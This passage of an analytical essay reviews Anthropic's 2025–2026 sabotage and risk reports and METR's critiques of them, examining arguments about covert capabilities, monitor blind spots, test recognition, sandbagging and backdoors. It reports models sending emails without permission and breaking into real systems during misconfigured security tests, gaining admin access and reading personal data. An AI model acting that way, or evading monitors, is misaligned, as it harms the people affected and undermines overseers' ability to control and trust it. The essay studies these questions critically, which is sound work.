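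The list would help a manager relying on DeepMind's original case to distinguish between two of the case's defeaters. The small number of human scores affects only the stealth tests, so it would not matter to a manager who was confident that the model lacked situational awareness. Sandbagging could affect both sets of tests, so any manager would have to decide how likely sandbagging was before relying on the case.

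## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a series of reports on the risks from its models between October 2025 and August 2026. METR, the AI evaluation group, reviewed five arguments from four of these reports, each within three months of publication, whereas the review of DeepMind's safety case took almost a year to appear. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk every time, but its criticism of the evidence became harsher.

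### The pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. They defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". They avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had reached a level of risk set in advance, when they were only describing the level they found.

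The argument rested on three general claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Bowman and colleagues did not think these claims were enough on their own, so they also examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as sabotage of safety research. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that its evidence was strong against harms that need long, reliable and undetected effort, and weaker against harms that a single action could cause.

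METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts the first claim and mostly accepts the other two. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, three significant issues and nine minor ones remained.

Some of METR's objections are about relevance, and one concerns what the fallacy researchers call a red herring. Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model was bad at complex tasks. METR replied that this was barely any evidence, because a very capable model can also be easy to trick.

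METR also questioned the sensitivity of a test in which Anthropic's researchers had deliberately trained a model to misbehave and checked whether auditors could find the problem. The auditors found it, but METR pointed out that the planted behaviour was broad, common and surprising, so the result gave little reason to think that auditors would find something rare or subtle.

METR disagreed most with the second claim. The claim covered complex tasks, but Anthropic also used it to argue that Opus 4 could not have been behaving well only because it recognised it was being tested. METR thought recognising a test might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. METR still considered hidden misalignment unlikely, because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 was not very capable.

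METR's questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is more useful to monitors if training has not rewarded or punished its content. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that this might not be true. METR tried to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing staff, but had completed only one interview when it published its review.

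### Relying on what happened after release

The next report was a condition that Anthropic had set for itself. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it expected later models to come close to its threshold for AI that can do AI research independently, and it promised a sabotage report for each, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. It published Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. The conclusion was again "very low but not negligible", but the argument had changed:

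1. Experience with earlier models and with training gives little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. An alignment assessment, a large set of tests and audits, found no such goals.
3. The model is unable to undermine that assessment.

The third claim supports the second, since a model that could undermine its assessment might pass it whatever its goals were. Anthropic admitted it expected narrowly targeted bad behaviour, such as a backdoor planted by tampering with the training data, to be especially hard to catch. It also reported that the model had sometimes sent emails without permission.

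METR agreed with the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried that the model might have recognised some of the tests. It also noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour and so might have missed more.

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence against frequent and obvious failures, but much weaker evidence against sabotage whose effects would appear only in a later model. They also could not have supported the decision to release Opus 4.6, because they came after it. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was also based on a clean record, though a far longer one.

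### A true conclusion with inadequate support

Later in February 2026, Anthropic extended its reporting from single models to the whole company with a *Risk Report*. The report reuses the first two claims of the Opus 4.6 argument and also covers the danger that AI might automate research and development and so speed up dangerous changes. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

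Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR (2026) gave its verdict on this section in May and found several faults in the survey:

- It had too few participants.
- Its questions were too coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers.
- METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give accurate answers to questions like these.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

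The argument also had a gap that a better survey could not have fixed. Anthropic had asked whether AI could automate research completely, but AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. Anthropic then prepared a revised text, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

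An argument can deserve criticism even if its conclusion is true. Suppose that nine models in ten are low-risk and that a company describes every model as low-risk without checking. It will be right 90 per cent of the time, but its reports will be useless, because they would be the same for the tenth model. A decision maker needs a method that would have led to a different conclusion if the risk had been high. METR's May review gives little reason to think that the staff survey was such a method.

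### How the August argument divides the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of 15 July. It focuses on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic's staff nevertheless used both models heavily for coding and generating data.

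The section on misalignment first divides the expected harm into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises by accident in training and does harm by one of eight listed routes. These are the pilot report's nine routes, minus leaks that damage the developer. Uncovered risk also comes from accidental misalignment in training but does harm by some other route. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or another AI put there on purpose.

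Anthropic takes a few pages to rate the second and third parts as low. For uncovered risk, it argues largely that it looked carefully for other routes and found only these eight. This relies on premise D from the infusion pump argument, that every hazard is on the list, and a careful search is the usual support for that premise. For engineered risk, Anthropic argues that a capable backdoor would be hard to insert without detection and that few people would have a motive.

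Most of the work goes into covered risk, which Anthropic divides again by the kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is what the company has already seen. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, while unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in certain situations. For each kind,

risk = P(it exists) × harm if nobody stops it × P(safeguards fail)

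| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nobody stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, taken together with the harm (claim 4) | See previous column | Low (claim 5) |

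The layout makes it easy to see what the argument in each row depends on. Known misalignment certainly exists, so the argument relies on it doing little harm and on safeguards usually stopping it. Pervasive misalignment has no rating for harm and a weak one for safeguards, so the argument depends almost entirely on it being very unlikely.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each takes account of the ones before it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and safeguards fail against misbehaviour in general 1 time in 10. The product is 1 in 1,000. But misalignment that has escaped every test is probably harder to catch than average. If safeguards fail against it half the time, the product is 1 in 200. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it claims only that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

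Claim 5 has a similar problem. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, that some would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If monitors catch 30 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of missing all ten out of ten is less than 3 per cent. But if the monitors have a blind spot for that type of behaviour, they are likely to miss all ten.

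### Would harmful conduct have left evidence?

Most of the table relies on Claim 1, which is not listed there. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. If that is true, harmful conduct would have left evidence. Anthropic has found no evidence of severe misalignment, so it infers that there probably is none.

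Like DeepMind's inference from failed tests, this argument relies on a lack of evidence, so it is only as strong as the chance that evidence would have been found if there were a problem.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has done something seriously harmful in secret. If monitoring would have revealed such conduct 95 per cent of the time, finding nothing reduces the suspicion to about 0.6 per cent. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that claim 1 is false and a model with covert capabilities would leave no trace. The suspicion then falls only to 2.6 per cent. More clean results from the same monitors cannot bring it below about 2.2 per cent, so Anthropic needs separate evidence for claim 1.

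The best evidence of this kind comes from experiments in which researchers know what there is to find. In its review of the pilot, METR recommended testing monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on known incidents. The August report includes evaluations of Anthropic's monitors. Claim 1 would be circular if it relied only on nobody ever having caught a model using covert capabilities.

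Anthropic lists four main limitations of its argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get bigger, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. The first and third are direct reasons to doubt the inference from lack of evidence. All four are open steps in the argument because nobody knows how to rule them out.

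#### Was anyone looking?

A clean record is evidence only about the places where somebody was checking. Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons had not covered contractor chats for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and changed its past rating for one category of these weapons as a result. The February report had therefore relied on a safeguard that was partly missing, much as the Nimrod safety case relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist.

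Those filters guard against dangerous users, so their absence does not show that Anthropic was failing to watch its models. But another disclosure in the August report does concern oversight of the models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, lists it in *Anthropic Risk Report* as an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. He also lists training that put considerable pressure on models' written reasoning, the problem METR had uncovered a year earlier.

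#### Would anyone have recognised the evidence?

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In one case, a model gained administrator access, changed system settings and read a user's personal information, according to *Anthropic нагоняет страху*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant about the company's warnings to investors.

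In a letter to Congress, Anthropic initially described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this view, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

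The assessment found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which supports claim 1 because the models did leave evidence. But the letter shows that finding evidence is not enough if people explain it away. When Anthropic published the August report, it had not yet reviewed the records of a separate incident that British government testers had reported. Its claim that known misalignment did little harm therefore rested on an incomplete account of what was known.

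### Limited capability and safeguards

In February, Anthropic described the risk from misalignment as very low. In June, it corrected the rating in the summary of Mythos 5's system card, the document that accompanies the model, from "low" to "very low", according to the card's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). Seven weeks later, it raised the rating to "low" but added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

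In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples in the confidential version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

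The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on the confidential report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither.

The same pattern runs through the first four arguments that METR reviewed:

| Argument | What rested on limited capability | What rested on safeguards or alignment tests | What persuaded METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claims 1 and 2, on complex tasks and on hiding reasoning | Claim 3, on goals, and monitoring | Limited capability and experience with earlier models |
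| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The model's inability to undermine its assessment | The assessment itself, and monitoring | The report's case, with weeks of public use as extra support |
| Automated research, February 2026 | The main claim | Not the main support | Its own tests, and no public reports of automation |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Claim 1, and the number of things a model would have to get right to do severe harm | The alignment assessment, and claims 5 and 6 on mitigation | Mainly limited capability |

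Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe, but each new model weakens that reason. Limited capability is also getting harder to demonstrate, because the models now do so well on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks that the tests no longer reveal much, as ai.rud.is notes. Safeguards could replace limited capability as the main argument for safety only if the evidence for them improved at least as fast as the models did, and METR's verdicts suggest that it has not.

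#### How fast the capability is growing

In November, after studying Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR thought AI's own contribution was probably the main reason. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

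Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which it defines as doubling the pace that research had before AI helped. Anthropic had concluded that its models were below this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the policy, thought it looked as if they had.

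Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts by saying that the details could help other companies go faster. That is a fair reason, but it leaves readers with an argument from expert opinion. METR's expertise is relevant, and it takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its staff disagreed about some of the estimates.

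### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic calls its policy on catastrophic risks the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version in force when it published the pilot report required an "affirmative case" once a model passed a certain threshold. The case had to identify the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

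Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, asks for a "strong argument" instead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes its main features:

- Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering threats, evidence, safeguards and past decisions.
- It keeps a public plan for improving safety, which it can change.
- Big advances in capability need approval from senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board.
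- It will "work towards" seeking full external review of its reports.
- One list sets out what Anthropic will do alone, and another what it thinks every developer should have to do.

A "strong argument" is a much looser standard than any the nuclear regulators used. At Darlington, each shutdown system had a numerical limit on how much of the time it could be unavailable. Assurance 2.0 has no single number, but it requires reviewers to deal with every credible doubt. Anthropic judges for itself whether its argument is strong, and Mowshowitz concludes that the policy depends on trust, because the company can also rewrite it at any time. Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research between the February and August reports.

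Under the policy, Anthropic is supposed to report the absolute risk from its models, even when they add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. This has one advantage over requiring developers to declare their models safe before using them, which gives them a reason to overstate their case. Because Anthropic only has to describe the risk, it could raise its rating from "very low" to "low" without having to shut anything down, though this also means that the rating may have no effect.

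### Should a company hold back?

OpenAI has called safety cases a "north star", a phrase that describes a guide rather than a requirement. Some of its decisions have been stricter. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

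OpenAI made these decisions for different reasons. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests, so OpenAI had evidence of a problem. OpenAI held back the earlier model because it lacked evidence that there was no problem, which is what a safety case is supposed to provide. METR's complaint about Anthropic's August report is also about missing evidence of safety. Delaying a release would not have settled the complaint, because the report is mostly about what models might do inside the company, where staff were already using them.

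Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that companies would probably be unable to make high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. Such a case would have to show, to a high standard, that the chance of catastrophe was very small. But he doubted that a relatively careful company would necessarily make the world safer by stopping on its own, since less careful companies would continue.

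Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company in a similar way. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if it is one of the leaders. He also points out that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June, when its safeguards against hacking were stronger. He thinks it probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

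Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy. One of Calvin's complaints was that version 3 of the policy had dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its competitors did. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Mowshowitz thinks the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

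Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, attacks the reasoning more directly. He notes that leaders of AI companies acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and justify building them by saying that their own companies can race more safely than competitors. Soares is not certain what the right choice is, but he argues that anyone who makes this excuse has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice.

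The two sides disagree partly about how much a careful company's participation raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent if only the less careful companies continue. If a careful company's example and research would reduce it to 18 per cent, the company should continue, even though it cannot make a safety case. If its presence speeds up the race and raises the chance to 22 per cent, it should stop. The company has a strong financial interest in believing that it lowers the risk, and confirmation bias is at least as likely here as it was in the Nimrod safety case.

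A rule that applied to every developer would remove most of the difficulty, because a company that stopped would no longer leave less careful rivals to continue without it. Amodei argued in June 2026 that governments should have the power to block model releases. A power limited to releases would not cover a model like Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily but the company never planned to release.
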